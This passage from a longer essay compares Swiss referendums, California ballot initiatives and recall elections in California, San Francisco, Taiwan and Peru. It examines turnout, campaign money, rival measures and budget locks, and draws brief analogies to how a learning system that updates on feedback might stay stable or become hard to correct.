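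About 11 of the 148 results, or 7%, went against the majority of the population. Leininger and Heyne also compared the results with what Parliament had wanted. When voters overruled Parliament, the population agreed with the voters in about 27 cases and with Parliament in about four. So low turnout did sometimes produce a result that most of the population opposed, but leaving these questions to Parliament would have done so more often.

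Turnout made little difference. When it was eight points higher, the gap between the actual yes vote and the population's yes vote was about one point smaller, and turnout had no clear link to the chance that the result went against the population's majority. Only nine of the 148 votes ended within two points of 50%, so few were close enough for such gaps to change the result.

These figures probably make the Swiss system look slightly better than it is. Some respondents claim afterwards to have backed the winner, which hides disagreement. Almost a quarter had no opinion and were left out of the calculation. An earlier study by Di Giacomo, cited by Leininger and Heyne, found that six of 60 votes in the 1980s, still only one in ten, would have gone the other way if everybody had taken part.

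The political scientist Georg Lutz examined 144 votes with the same kind of data. He estimated that full turnout would have moved the yes share by five to ten points in half of them and by less in the rest. He also found that the bias from incomplete turnout was smaller in the more important votes, although some close and important ones could have turned out differently. The bias did not consistently hurt the left (Lutz and Marsh, 2007, *Introduction*).

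Lutz also asked what would happen if voters knew more. Non-voters tended to be less informed and further to the right, so the right might have gained if they had voted without learning more. Better-informed voters, however, leaned left. Without compulsory voting, which the canton of Vaud once tried, raising turnout probably requires people to become more interested and better informed, and they might then vote differently from how they told the survey they would. Estimates of what "everybody" wants therefore depend on whether they measure people's current views or the views people would hold after thinking about the question.

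### Three votes on immigration

Immigration is the obvious place to look for volatility, because the Swiss keep voting on it. Swissinfo's *June 14 votes* (2026) counts twenty initiatives on the subject in 60 years. The pressure behind them is real, as the population has grown by about 1.7 million since free movement with the European Union began in 2002, mainly through immigration, according to ch.ch. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which has the most seats in Parliament, has led the recent campaigns.

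| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Annual limits on immigration, with three years to renegotiate treaties that conflict with them | 50.3% yes |
| September 2020 | An end to free movement with the EU | 61.7% no |
| June 2026 | A population below 10 million until 2050, and an end to free movement if the limit is exceeded for two years | 55% no |

The 2014 initiative is the only one of these attempts to have passed in the last half-century (Keaten, 2026, *Early vote tally shows Switzerland rejecting bid to cap population*). It passed by fewer than 20,000 votes out of about 2.9 million.

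Swiss voters could have voted yes in 2014 and no twice afterwards without changing their views, because the three proposals were different. The later two put the treaties with the EU more plainly at risk, so somebody who wanted fewer immigrants but also wanted to keep the treaties could have supported only the first. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) reports that the pollster Urs Bieri gave a similar explanation to Swiss public radio and television after the 2026 vote. He said people were worried about population growth, but the proposed solution did not convince them.

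The broader record gives little support to the fear of constant reversals. Between 1891 and mid-March 2022, campaigners launched 493 federal initiatives. Of these, 348 gathered enough signatures, 227 came to a vote and 25 passed, according to Schaub and Bühlmann. That is 11% of those that reached voters and 5% of those launched. Because voters reject about nine in ten initiatives, they create few new policies that they could later reverse. Swiss critics have often made the opposite complaint. In the 1990s, economists accused direct democracy of blocking reform and favouring the status quo.

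Voters sometimes approve what they once refused. Establishing paid maternity leave took five votes over six decades. Voters rejected a maternity insurance act in June 1999 and approved a different scheme in September 2004. A corporate tax reform failed in 2017 and passed two years later, after Parliament had added money for the state pension. Politicians respond to a defeat by returning with a better proposal. Many apparent reversals are therefore responses to a revised offer.

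The pension votes come closer to a true reversal. In September 2016, 59% of voters rejected a 10% increase in the state pension. In March 2024, 58% approved a thirteenth monthly payment each year, an increase of about 8%. The proposals were similar, but they were more than seven years and a period of inflation apart, so voters may have had good reasons to change their minds.

### Decisions that do not fit together

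The record on consistency is worse. In 2014 voters approved immigration limits that were incompatible with the free-movement agreement, which entitles EU citizens to live in Switzerland if they have a job there. Voters had approved that same agreement in 2000, by 67%, as part of a package of seven treaties.

The EU refused to negotiate over limits. In December 2016, with the three years nearly over, Parliament passed a law that contained none. The law required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report vacancies to public job centres first, which gave people registered there a head start. The People's Party accused Parliament of ignoring the constitution. The accusation had some merit, because the constitution still calls for annual limits and none have been set.

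Parliament had to guess how voters would answer a question they had not been asked. As with the parking permits and the garage, what many people wanted on one question probably depended on another. Frequent voting later let them answer the missing question. The 2020 initiative made voters choose between keeping and ending free movement, and they kept it by a wide margin. This counts in favour of voting on linked questions one after another, although it took six years and a legislature willing to interpret the first result loosely.

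The pension initiative that voters approved in March 2024 promised an extra payment by 2026, at a cost of roughly 4 billion francs a year, but did not say who would pay for it. On the same day, about 75% of voters rejected a proposal to raise the retirement age, which would have saved money. Parliament later settled that pensioners would receive the payment every December from 2026, but had more difficulty agreeing on how to fund it. The government proposed raising value-added tax. In 2025, one chamber of Parliament backed combining the tax rise with higher payroll contributions, while the other backed the tax rise alone. Because the constitution sets maximum rates for value-added tax, any rise above them needs the approval of a majority of both voters and cantons. An electorate can therefore approve a benefit and later reject the tax meant to fund it.

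In June 2026, voters in Vaud wrote a minimum wage into the cantonal constitution and, on the same day, rejected both of the laws that would have carried it out. Each law set the wage at 23 francs an hour, but the government's version let collective labour agreements take precedence in certain cases. Swissinfo reports that it is now unclear what form the minimum wage will take.

This can happen even if no voter is confused. Suppose that 55 voters in 100 want a minimum wage, of whom 35 would accept either of two proposed laws, ten would accept only the first and ten only the second. A vote on the principle passes with 55 votes, but each law fails with 45. Parliament can still write a third law, so a result like this delays the policy more than it ends it.

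### Who puts the questions

The initiative dates from 1891, when its supporters wanted to give a voice to groups that Parliament ignored, but outsiders have never dominated it. In Schaub and Bühlmann's collection, Rochat, Milic and Braun Binder identified the sponsors of 470 initiatives launched up to 2019. Single parties sponsored 27%, small citizens' groups or individuals sponsored 17%, and associations and alliances sponsored most of the rest. Among initiatives that reached a vote, the parties' share was about 35%, and the share from small citizens' groups and individuals was below 10%.

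Collecting signatures is one reason for the difference. Initiatives with a sitting member of Parliament on the committee gathered enough signatures 77% of the time, compared with 36% for those with no past, present or future member. This does not prove that politicians' involvement helps, because they may join causes that are already popular. They join many committees, and in the summer of 1998 one member sat on ten at once.

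Most politicians who collect signatures for initiatives, even though they can propose laws in Parliament, do so because they lose there. The Social Democrats have launched more initiatives than any other party, and the People's Party has been especially active since 2000. Both sit in the government, but shifting majorities around the centre often outvote them. Parties also use some initiatives to advertise themselves before an election. The people who set the agenda for Swiss votes are therefore usually insiders on the losing side, and they give voters choices that the parliamentary majority would not have offered.

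Parliament often responds to such a proposal with a counter-proposal. According to research by Gabriela Rohner that the same chapter cites, it answered 14% of initiatives with a direct counter-proposal and 39% with an indirect one, and the committee withdrew its initiative in about a quarter of these cases. Counter-proposals usually adopt only part of what an initiative demands, but they are much more likely to pass. In June 2026, for example, voters in Basel City rejected a ban on killing pigeons to control their numbers, while about 68% approved a counter-proposal that left out the ban and set up a four-year trial of other measures. The committee risks losing to a milder version if it asks for too much, but Parliament also risks losing to the committee if it offers nothing.

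The 11% success rate understates what initiatives achieve. Sponsors can withdraw an initiative in return for legislative concessions, and an initiative that loses the vote can still influence later legislation.

Referendums have their largest effect before anybody votes. Because opponents can force a vote on almost any new act, Swiss governments hold long, wide consultations to find a version that groups able to organise a referendum will tolerate. This protects against sudden changes, but it favours groups with money and members. In the same collection, Schaub and Frick find that groups with few resources face a real disadvantage in gathering signatures for referendums, where time is short, but not necessarily for initiatives. The prospect of a vote can also slow the government down when speed matters. In late 2021, critics accused it of delaying measures against Covid-19 to avoid upsetting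 voters before a ballot on the Covid-19 act.

The government also chooses the date of each vote and what else is on the ballot. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a climate law. Two initiatives to restrict pesticides were on the same ballot, and many commentators thought these had brought out rural voters who also defeated the climate law. That explanation is plausible, but a government would find it hard to use this effect deliberately, because Flick Witzig and Vatter, also in Schaub and Bühlmann, looked at about 20 years of votes and found no policy area that reliably raises turnout. Milic did find that people decide somewhat less carefully when the ballot is crowded, which could tip a close result.

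### What slows a decision down

Supporters of an initiative have 18 months to collect signatures, and Parliament then has 30 months to decide what to recommend, so four years can pass before the government has to set a date for the vote. Short-lived public anger will not sustain an initiative for that long. The delay also gives Parliament time to prepare a counter-proposal and the initiative's committee time to accept it.

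The double majority blocks some changes that most voters want. In 2013, 54.3% of voters approved a family policy amendment meant to improve childcare and help women return to work, but most cantons rejected it. The rule gives extra weight to small, rural and conservative cantons, so it makes the constitution more stable without making decisions more representative. Leininger and Heyne found that the rule made no difference to their count of unrepresentative results.

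Voters also receive an official booklet on every proposal, in which an initiative's committee can make its own case without government editing. The booklet for June 2021 ran to more than 140 pages, 40 of them on the climate law, and few people can have read it all. But Milic found that even on crowded ballots, a large share of voters could give reasons for their choice that related to the proposal, and that voters tended to be better informed when the campaign was intense.

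Parliament's role in carrying out the results is probably the most important safeguard against incoherent combinations of them, as the 2016 law shows. It is also the least democratic safeguard, because representatives decide how much of a popular vote to honour. Opponents can check them by demanding a referendum on the law or starting a new initiative, as the People's Party did before the 2020 vote.

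Every federal initiative passes through most of these stages, so we cannot use the Swiss record to separate the effects of frequent voting from those of the delays and checks around it. The record does show that frequent voting can coexist with these delays and checks for more than a century with few abrupt reversals. It also shows that decisions still contradict each other at times, and that somebody has to resolve the contradictions.

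A learning system that takes in continuous feedback should stay fairly stable if each change has to wait, be compared with a rival version and be checked by someone against earlier commitments. Without those steps, the same feedback should produce more reversals and more inconsistent behaviour, even if the people giving it are as representative as Swiss voters.

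## The California record: money, conflicting measures and locked budgets

California votes often but lacks most of these steps. An initiative can reach the ballot without any negotiation, and the Legislature usually cannot fix it after it passes. The election of 3 November 2026, when Californians decided fourteen statewide measures, shows what can happen under these rules when a lot of money is at stake.

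The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored Proposition 40, a one-time tax of up to 5% on the assets of about 200 billionaires. Health care would have received 90% of the revenue. Opponents put two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, on the same ballot, each with a clause that would have voided any conflicting measure that won fewer yes votes. *General Election* (Johnson, 2026) gives the official summaries.

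| Measure | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | A one-time tax on billionaires' assets | 52% no |
| Proposition 41 | No new state taxes exempt from the state spending limit; audits of programmes funded by new special taxes | Rejected |
| Proposition 42 | No new state taxes on personal property (anything people own except real estate); limits on retroactive taxes | 51.3% yes |
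| Proposition 43 | A two-thirds vote, instead of a simple majority, for local special taxes that citizens propose | Rejected |
| Proposition 3 | A permanent extension of higher tax rates on incomes above about $371,000 | Approved |

The figure for Proposition 40 comes from ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), and the figure for Proposition 42 from Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026). Both figures could still change slightly because the state has until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

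Opponents of Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, outspent its supporters by more than ten to one (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Their fund reached $378 million by Lost Coast Outpost's count, most of it from technology billionaires. Billionaires contributed $159 million to Proposition 42 (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). These sums overlap because a single committee fought Proposition 40 and promoted both rival measures. Its largest donor, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, gave $102 million (Wallace, *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*, 2026). Campaigns on all fourteen measures spent nearly $1 billion, a record for state ballot measures (Turlock Journal, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*, 2026).

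This was a reasonable investment for the donors. State analysts expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars, so $378 million was less than 2% of what billionaires stood to lose. The patients who would have gained from the tax had far more votes but no comparable way to pool their money.

### A rival measure as a weapon

When two California ballot measures conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. Opponents can therefore stop a proposal either by persuading people to vote against it or by writing a rival that slightly more people will vote for.

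Suppose 100 people vote on a tax and on a rival measure that would cancel it.

| Voters | Vote on the tax | Vote on the rival | Preference if only one can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | No | Tax |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Tax |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Rival |
| 40 | No | Yes | Rival |

The tax gets 60 yes votes and the rival gets 65, so the rival cancels the tax, even though 55 of the 100 voters would rather have the tax. This happens because the 20 people in the second row, who prefer the tax, also like the rival and vote for it. A Swiss ballot with a direct counter-proposal would ask them which of the two they preferred, and the tax would win.

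Under California's rule, supporters of a tax are safer voting against every rival measure, whatever its merits. The union's campaign urged them to do this, with signs that read "Yes on 40. No on 41 and 42" in a photograph published by LAist. But voters first have to know that the measures conflict, and the rivals' sponsors had little reason to tell them. They presented Proposition 42 as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, though Wallace notes that the tax would have reached retirement savings only in certain accounts worth more than $10 million.

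The rule has caused problems before. In June 1988 Californians approved two campaign finance measures, Propositions 68 and 73. The state's highest court held in 1990 that the two were competing schemes, so only Proposition 73, which had more votes, could take effect. Federal courts then struck down most of Proposition 73, leaving very little of the reform voters had approved. One part that survived was a ban on public funding of election campaigns, and the 2026 ballot included a measure to repeal it.

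The voiding clauses proved unnecessary in 2026 because voters rejected the billionaire tax, but Proposition 42 still took effect. John Laird, who chairs the state Senate's budget committee, told Yu and colleagues that he had never imagined it passing on its own. Legislators who disliked Proposition 40 but might have supported a better-designed tax on assets can no longer pass one unless another popular vote restores that option. They had shown little interest in doing so, as the few such bills since 2020 all died in committee.

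It is hard to say whether the two results form an incoherent bundle. They are compatible, and some voters must have wanted both, since 52% and 51.3% add up to more than 100%. If the same people voted on both measures, between 3% and 51% of them rejected the tax and approved the ban. Only records of individual ballots could narrow that range.

Walters (2026), *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, describes the results as part of a long record of resistance to taxes. That fits Propositions 40 and 42, but voters also extended the high-income tax, refused to make local taxes harder to pass, and approved local taxes the same day. Brandon Castillo, a ballot measure strategist, told Lost Coast Outpost that voters will pay for a good cause if they believe the money will reach it. Proposition 3 had an advantage because it continued a familiar tax and sent the money to schools.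 On this reading, voters were fairly consistent and distinguished a familiar tax on income from an untried tax on wealth.

### Bargaining before anyone votes

Some of the most important decisions about the 2026 ballot came in June. Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative until shortly before the state finalises the ballot, even after gathering enough signatures to qualify. Sponsors can therefore offer to withdraw an initiative in exchange for something they want.

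The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes several deals in the last week before the deadline. The ride-hailing company Uber and the state's trial lawyers had each prepared a measure aimed at the other, and both withdrew their measures under an agreement with legislators. Hospitals and health care unions did the same with a proposal to cap hospital executives' pay and another to restrict the unions' spending. Proposition 43 reached the ballot through a deal between state leaders and the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group.

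A withdrawn measure can still change the law. In 2018 the soft drinks industry qualified an initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to raise, then withdrew it after the Legislature banned new local taxes on sugary drinks until 2031. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, used the same method that week to obtain a consumer privacy law. Such bargaining can serve the public or a single industry, and in either case voters don't get to vote on the measure. One advantage over the ballot is that legislators can amend a compromise later.

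Bargaining over the billionaire tax failed. ABC News reports that the union offered in June to accept a rate of 2% instead of 5%, but Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the tax remained fundamentally flawed. In CPA Practice Advisor's *After Newsom Couldn’t Stop It, California Braces for Billionaire Tax Brawl*, the union's leader says Newsom would not consider any tax on billionaires, while the president of a business group calls the union's demands "extremely unrealistic".

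The union may have asked for too much. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, if rejecting the measure meant no tax, a median voter whose ideal rate was 2% would have accepted the smaller tax and refused the larger one. But the rate was only one of several objections, and the billionaires might have fought a 2% tax just as hard.

### How much of the budget voters have locked

Critics have long argued that initiatives make California ungovernable because voters demand spending in one measure, forbid taxes in another and leave legislators to balance the budget. They almost always cite the same two measures.

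Proposition 13, which nearly two-thirds of voters approved in June 1978, caps the property tax at 1% of a property's assessed value and limits increases in that value to 2% a year until the property changes hands. A house assessed at $100,000 in 1978 and kept by the same owner would be assessed at no more than about $259,000 in 2026, and the basic tax would be about $2,600. Someone who bought the identical house next door for $1 million would pay $10,000. Proposition 13 also requires two-thirds of each house of the Legislature to approve any increase in state taxes.

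Proposition 98, which passed in 1988 with just under 51% of the vote, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount each year. A formula sets the amount from state revenue, school attendance and personal income. Later legislatures can suspend the guarantee for a year, but only by a two-thirds vote, a much larger majority than the measure itself received.

In a 2005 article, *Direct Democracy and Fiscal Gridlock*, the economist John Matsusaka tested the claim that voter initiatives had made California ungovernable. He estimated that initiatives committed at most 32% of the 2003–04 state budget in advance, mostly under Proposition 98, and probably a good deal less, because legislators would have spent much of that money on schools anyway. He also found few serious obstacles to raising revenue, since Proposition 13 limits property taxes but leaves the state free to raise others,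 such as income and sales taxes.

This is good evidence against the claim that voters had tied up nearly the whole budget, but weaker evidence that initiatives did little harm. A third of the budget is a large share to make hard to cut, because in a recession the legislature may need to cut everything else more deeply. A count of committed spending also leaves out the two-thirds rule for taxes, which may matter more than any spending guarantee. Under that rule, the legislature can in principle raise taxes, but an increase with only 60% support fails.

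One such rule came from the Legislature itself. The two-thirds vote that California long required to pass a budget dated from an amendment that legislators put on the ballot in 1933. In 2010 citizens used an initiative, Proposition 25, to replace it with a simple majority. On the same day they approved Proposition 26, which made budgets harder to fund by requiring a two-thirds vote for many charges that the state had treated as fees. Legislators have generally passed budgets on time since then, which suggests that the old budget rule had caused much of the visible gridlock.

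The 2026 election adds evidence on both sides. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so Proposition 13's rule did not stop them from taxing assets. They lacked the political will to do it, even though the state has run deficits four years in a row, according to Yu and colleagues. Proposition 42 is a stricter lock because it removes an option even from a unanimous legislature.

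Earlier budget locks also affect what people propose next. The union wrote Proposition 40 so that its revenue would be exempt from the school guarantee and from the spending limit that voters approved in 1979. Without the exemptions, those rules would have diverted some of the money from health care. But the exemptions gave school groups a reason to oppose the tax, and the state's largest teachers' union did. The political scientist Thad Kousser told Lost Coast Outpost that directing almost all the revenue to health care was "an unforced error". The exemptions also gave Proposition 41's sponsors a target, and their measure banned such exemptions.

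A simple majority of voters can still pass an initiative that imposes a two-thirds requirement. Legislators have proposed that any initiative creating a supermajority rule should have to pass by that same supermajority. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* (2026) reports that legislators first scheduled a vote on this proposal for 2024 and then moved it to 2026. It was not among the fourteen measures that went to voters.

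### Which reversals reflect changed opinion

Californians have voted on several subjects more than once, so the results can be checked for volatility. The vote shares below are from official counts.

| Subject | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and theft sentences | Proposition 47 (2014): reduce them | 59.6% yes |
| | Proposition 20 (2020): undo part of the reduction | 61.7% no |
| | Proposition 36 (2024): undo part of the reduction | 68.4% yes |
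| Same-sex marriage | Proposition 22 (2000): ban it by statute | 61.4% yes |
| | Proposition 8 (2008): ban it in the constitution | 52.2% yes |
| | Proposition 3 (2024): guarantee a right to marry | 62.6% yes |
| Local rent control | Proposition 10 (2018): allow more of it | 59.4% no |
| | Proposition 21 (2020): allow more of it | 59.9% no |
| | Proposition 33 (2024): allow more of it | 60.0% no |

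Support for same-sex marriage rose steadily across the three votes, which spanned 24 years. It also rose in surveys by the Public Policy Institute of California, from less than half of adults in 2008 to about three-quarters in the early 2020s. The final vote also changed little in practice, since same-sex couples had been able to marry again since 2013, when a federal court ruling against Proposition 8 took effect.

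The votes on sentencing are harder to interpret. Proposition 47 turned some drug and theft felonies into misdemeanours. Proposition 36 later turned some of them back and created what CalMatters describes as a category of "treatment-mandated" crimes. The 2020 vote is evidence against the idea that a small electorate passed Proposition 47 and a larger one corrected it. Turnout was unusually low in November 2014 but very high in 2020, when voters still refused by more than three to two to undo the earlier reform.

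Between 2020 and 2024, fentanyl deaths and reports of shoplifting rose, and voters in other elections also took a harsher view of crime. Californians may have blamed Proposition 47 for more than it caused, but acting on a mistaken belief is different from switching sides at random. The proposals also differed in content, so the 30-point swing between the two votes probably overstates the change in opinion.

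California voters rejected rent control measures three times in six years, and the share opposed varied by less than one percentage point. The issue kept returning to the ballot because the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, a Los Angeles nonprofit, kept sponsoring it. The state's leading apartment lobby eventually responded with Proposition 34, which passed narrowly in 2024 and requires the foundation to spend much of its money directly on patients. Like Proposition 42, it was meant to prevent the next campaign as well as win the current one.

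Locked laws help explain why such subjects keep returning to the ballot, because rules meant to prevent reversals can lead to frequent ones. Legislators can adjust an ordinary criminal sentence every year, in small steps. Once voters have set the sentence by initiative, changing it substantially usually takes another statewide campaign, and campaigners prefer large changes that are easy to explain.

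Voters' decisions do not always settle policy either. The death penalty has remained law in California, though its use has followed the governor. Voters upheld it the last time they voted on it, but the state has executed nobody since 2006, and Newsom commuted all death row sentences in November 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

### What campaign money can do

Support for the billionaire tax fell as the campaign went on. An August poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley found 48% in favour and 41% against, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026). Polls by the Public Policy Institute of California found 52% in favour and 46% against in early September, then 46% in favour and 52% against in mid-October, according to Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition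 40* (2026). On election day, the yes vote was about 48%, the same as in the August poll, but the no vote was 11 points higher. Most undecided voters seem to have voted to leave things as they were.

The money may not have decided the result, because Newsom, the teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also opposed the tax, and their opposition might have been enough in a close race. The same committee did worse when it campaigned for measures. Of the two it backed, one failed and the other passed with 51.3%.

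This pattern matches Elisabeth Gerber's finding in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking initiatives than at passing them. A plausible reason is that voters who feel unsure tend to vote no, so opponents only have to create doubt.

Later research has challenged the finding. Sponsors spend most when their measure is in trouble, so a simple comparison will link heavy spending with defeat even if every dollar helped. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser tried to correct for this in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), using California data from 1976 to 2004 and factors that should affect how much a side spends but not how popular the measure is. They found that spending in favour substantially raised a measure's chances of passing, just as spending against lowered them. Their result depends on the assumption that these factors don't affect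 popularity, but Thomas Stratmann had reached a similar result in 2006 by comparing areas of California that saw different amounts of television advertising about the same measures. He found that supporters' advertisements worked at least as well as opponents'.

The 2020 campaign for California's Proposition 22 fits the later research better. Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million on the measure, which let them treat their drivers as independent contractors, and it won 58.6% of the vote. It also requires a seven-eighths vote of the Legislature for most amendments.

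Money therefore seems to help supporters of a measure as well as opponents. Opponents still have more ways to win, an advantage that estimates of advertising's effects do not capture. They can defeat the measure, pass a rival that gets more votes, or make a deal with its sponsors to withdraw it before the deadline.

### Whether initiatives bring policy closer to the majority

Even an initiative system open to money could follow public opinion better than a legislature does, since lobbyists spend money on legislatures too. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), Matsusaka checked whether each American state's policy on ten prominent issues was the one most of its residents wanted. It was in 59% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 18 to 19% higher in states that allow initiatives. If initiatives mainly let rich minorities override everyone else, the rate should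 have been lower in those states.

One weakness of this comparison is that states that allow initiatives are concentrated in the West and differ from the others in many respects. The choice of issues may also matter. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies and likewise found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. But the initiative was not among the largest influences they identified, which were how professional the legislature was, whether its members faced term limits, and how much attention an issue received. Initiatives probably help somewhat on issues that people care about, and there is little evidence that they make policy less representative overall.

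Studies of this kind also need a stable majority opinion to compare policy with. A majority of likely voters in the September poll supported the billionaire tax, but a majority of actual voters in November opposed it. The November figure is the better measure of what Californians want if the campaign informed voters, for instance about the risk that billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax, but the September figure is better if the campaign mainly confused or frightened them. The same problem arose with Swiss non-voters, whose views might have changed if they had followed the campaign.

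A learning system that turns each approved behaviour into a binding constraint on later updates is likely to become steadily harder to correct, and some constraints will probably remain after the disputes that produced them have ended. The system's answers will probably be stable where users' opinions are stable. But organised groups are likely to gain influence by submitting rival proposals and by bargaining with the developer over which proposals users get to judge.

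## Recall elections: what happens when officials can be removed at any time

California voters re-elected Governor Gray Davis in November 2002 and recalled him in October 2003. An initiative they pass, by contrast, can bind the state for decades. Only about two dozen countries provide for recall in their constitutions, and several of those limit it to regional or local officials, according to Verfassungsblog (2025).

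### How a governor can lose to someone with fewer votes

Most recall campaigns in California fail before reaching a vote. According to the California Secretary of State, only 11 of 182 attempts to recall state officials have reached the ballot, including two of the 57 attempts against governors.

Petitioners needed 1,495,709 valid signatures, including some from at least five counties, to force a recall vote on Governor Gavin Newsom in 2021. A court gave them four extra months to collect signatures because of Covid-19, and the petition would probably have failed without the extension.

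Before Proposition 5, voters used one ballot to decide whether to remove the governor and who should take over. Removal required a majority, but the replacement candidate with the most votes won, however small their share. The governor could not run as a replacement. A governor with 49% support could therefore lose the office to someone with far less support.

In September 2021, 7.94 million people voted to keep Newsom and 4.89 million voted to remove him, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* (2021). On the second question, who should replace him, the conservative radio host Larry Elder led with 3.56 million votes. If 1.53 million of Newsom's supporters had voted to remove him and changed nothing else on their ballots, Elder would have become governor with little more than half as many votes as the 6.4 million still cast to keep Newsom. Elder's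 total probably understates his support, because about 5.5 million voters skipped the replacement question, as Newsom's campaign had urged Democrats to do.

State senator Josh Newman did lose his seat this way in 2018. About 42% voted to keep him, and his successor, Ling Ling Chang, won with about 34% of the votes on the second question. Newman's opponents had targeted him for supporting a fuel tax increase, which voters statewide refused to repeal five months later. He won the seat back from Chang in 2020.

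The old ballot also made voters answer two linked questions at once. A Democrat who was tired of Newsom might have wanted him out only if another Democrat replaced him, but could not vote that way. Proposition 5 separates the two decisions. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 5* (2026) explains that the lieutenant governor immediately takes over from a recalled governor, either until voters elect a new governor or, if the recall comes later in the term, until the term ends. Newman himself carried the amendment through the Legislature. Republican legislators opposed it, and Wolffe reports that they argued it would dilute voters' power.

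### Why Davis lost and Newsom survived

Davis began his second term amid a large state deficit and anger over an electricity crisis and higher vehicle fees. A Republican congressman, Darrell Issa, gave $2 million to the recall campaign, but CalMatters' *Are recalls rare?* identifies the film star Arnold Schwarzenegger's candidacy as the decisive change. Voters removed Davis by 55.4% to 44.6%. Schwarzenegger won 4.21 million votes in a field of 135 candidates, while 4.01 million people voted to keep Davis, according to Ballotpedia's *Gray Davis recall, Governor of California (2003)*. With 200,000 fewer votes, Schwarzenegger could still have become governor even though fewer people had voted for him than for keeping Davis.

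The Public Policy Institute of California found that opposition to recalling Governor Newsom held steady in its March, May and September 2021 surveys and closely matched his share of the vote in 2018. Democrats had a 22-point lead in voter registration, and nine in ten of them voted no. The state spent about $200 million on the recall election, and voters kept the governor they had elected three years earlier.

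Neither vote is good evidence of volatility, because voters removed only the governor whose popularity had collapsed. Newman's case is stronger evidence, because the same district elected him, removed him and elected him again within four years. But the recall took place at a June primary, and he won both times in presidential elections, when turnout was much higher. The results may therefore reflect a change in who voted more than a change in opinion.

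### Two electorates and one road in San Francisco

The Great Highway runs along San Francisco's Pacific coast. Under an earlier compromise, part of it was open to cars only on weekdays. In 2024 Joel Engardio and four other members of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, put Proposition K on the ballot to permanently close a two-mile stretch to cars and create a park.

Almost 55% of voters citywide approved Proposition K in November 2024, but most voters in Engardio's District 4, where residents feared extra traffic, opposed it. Four weeks after the election, opponents filed notice of a recall, citing his support for the measure, according to Ballotpedia's *Joel Engardio recall, San Francisco, California (2024)*. They gathered 10,523 valid signatures, 612 more than they needed. In September 2025, District 4 voters removed Engardio with 62.7% of the vote on a turnout of 43%.

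The two votes could have opposite results without anyone changing their mind about the road, because the whole city voted on the road and only District 4 voted on Engardio. Mission Local (2025) found a strong correlation between opposition to Proposition K in 2024 and support for the recall. It also found that the precincts with the strongest support for the recall had supported Engardio most strongly in 2022. Voters there had evidently changed their view of him, probably because of the road.

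The recall left the highway closed. Opponents of the closure had lost the citywide vote on it, but they were a majority in the district and could remove the supervisor who had championed it. A supervisor in a similar position now has a strong reason to side with the district even when most of the city disagrees. That may be what district representation is for, but it makes it harder to propose citywide policies that mainly burden one district.

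### Taiwan's mass recall

In January 2024, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature. The main opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally then passed measures that paralysed the Constitutional Court and cut the government's budget. In response, civil society groups petitioned to recall KMT legislators, according to International IDEA's *Opposition legislators face massive civil society driven recall votes* (2025).

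On 26 July 2025, 24 KMT legislators in Taiwan and the mayor of Hsinchu faced recall votes. Seven more KMT legislators faced them on 23 August. Voters kept all 31 legislators and the mayor. If 12 of the legislators had lost in July, the DPP would have immediately taken control of the legislature.

A recall in Taiwan succeeds only if yes votes outnumber no votes and equal at least 25% of the district's eligible voters. Hsu and Chen (2025), in *All 24 KMT lawmakers, Hsinchu mayor survive recall votes*, report that seven of July's 25 recalls met the 25% requirement. But more people voted no than yes in all 25, so the requirement did not affect any result.

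Low turnout did not decide these votes either. Turnout in July was 56.22%, and The Diplomat (2025) attributes the result to the districts' traditional lean towards the KMT. Recalls of district legislators are limited in this way because the electorate that chose the legislator votes again. The campaign might have succeeded if many KMT voters had changed their minds, but the results mostly repeated those of the previous election.

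Recall used to be much harder in Taiwan. In February 2015, about 97% of those who voted wanted to remove the legislator Alex Tsai, but he kept his seat because only about 25% of eligible voters took part and the law required half. In 2016 legislators replaced that rule with the present one, which requires yes votes from a quarter of eligible voters. Voters in Kaohsiung used it in 2020 to remove their mayor, Han Kuo-yu, who is now speaker of the legislature.

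The opposition tightened the rules again just before the mass recall. An amendment passed in December 2024 requires people who sign a recall petition to supply a copy of their identity card, and sets penalties of up to five years in prison or a fine of up to NT$1 million (about US$30,000), according to the Taipei Times (2025). The cabinet asked legislators to reconsider, but they refused by 60 votes to 51. In June 2026, legislators amended the same act to let some people with criminal convictions stand for office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature eases candidacy restrictions for some offenders* (2026).

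### Peru, where recall became routine

*Recall referendums in Peruvian municipalities* (Welp, 2016) counts more than 5,000 local officials who faced recall votes between 1997 and 2013, in 747 municipalities, or about 45% of the country's municipalities. Peru has used recall more intensively than any other country.

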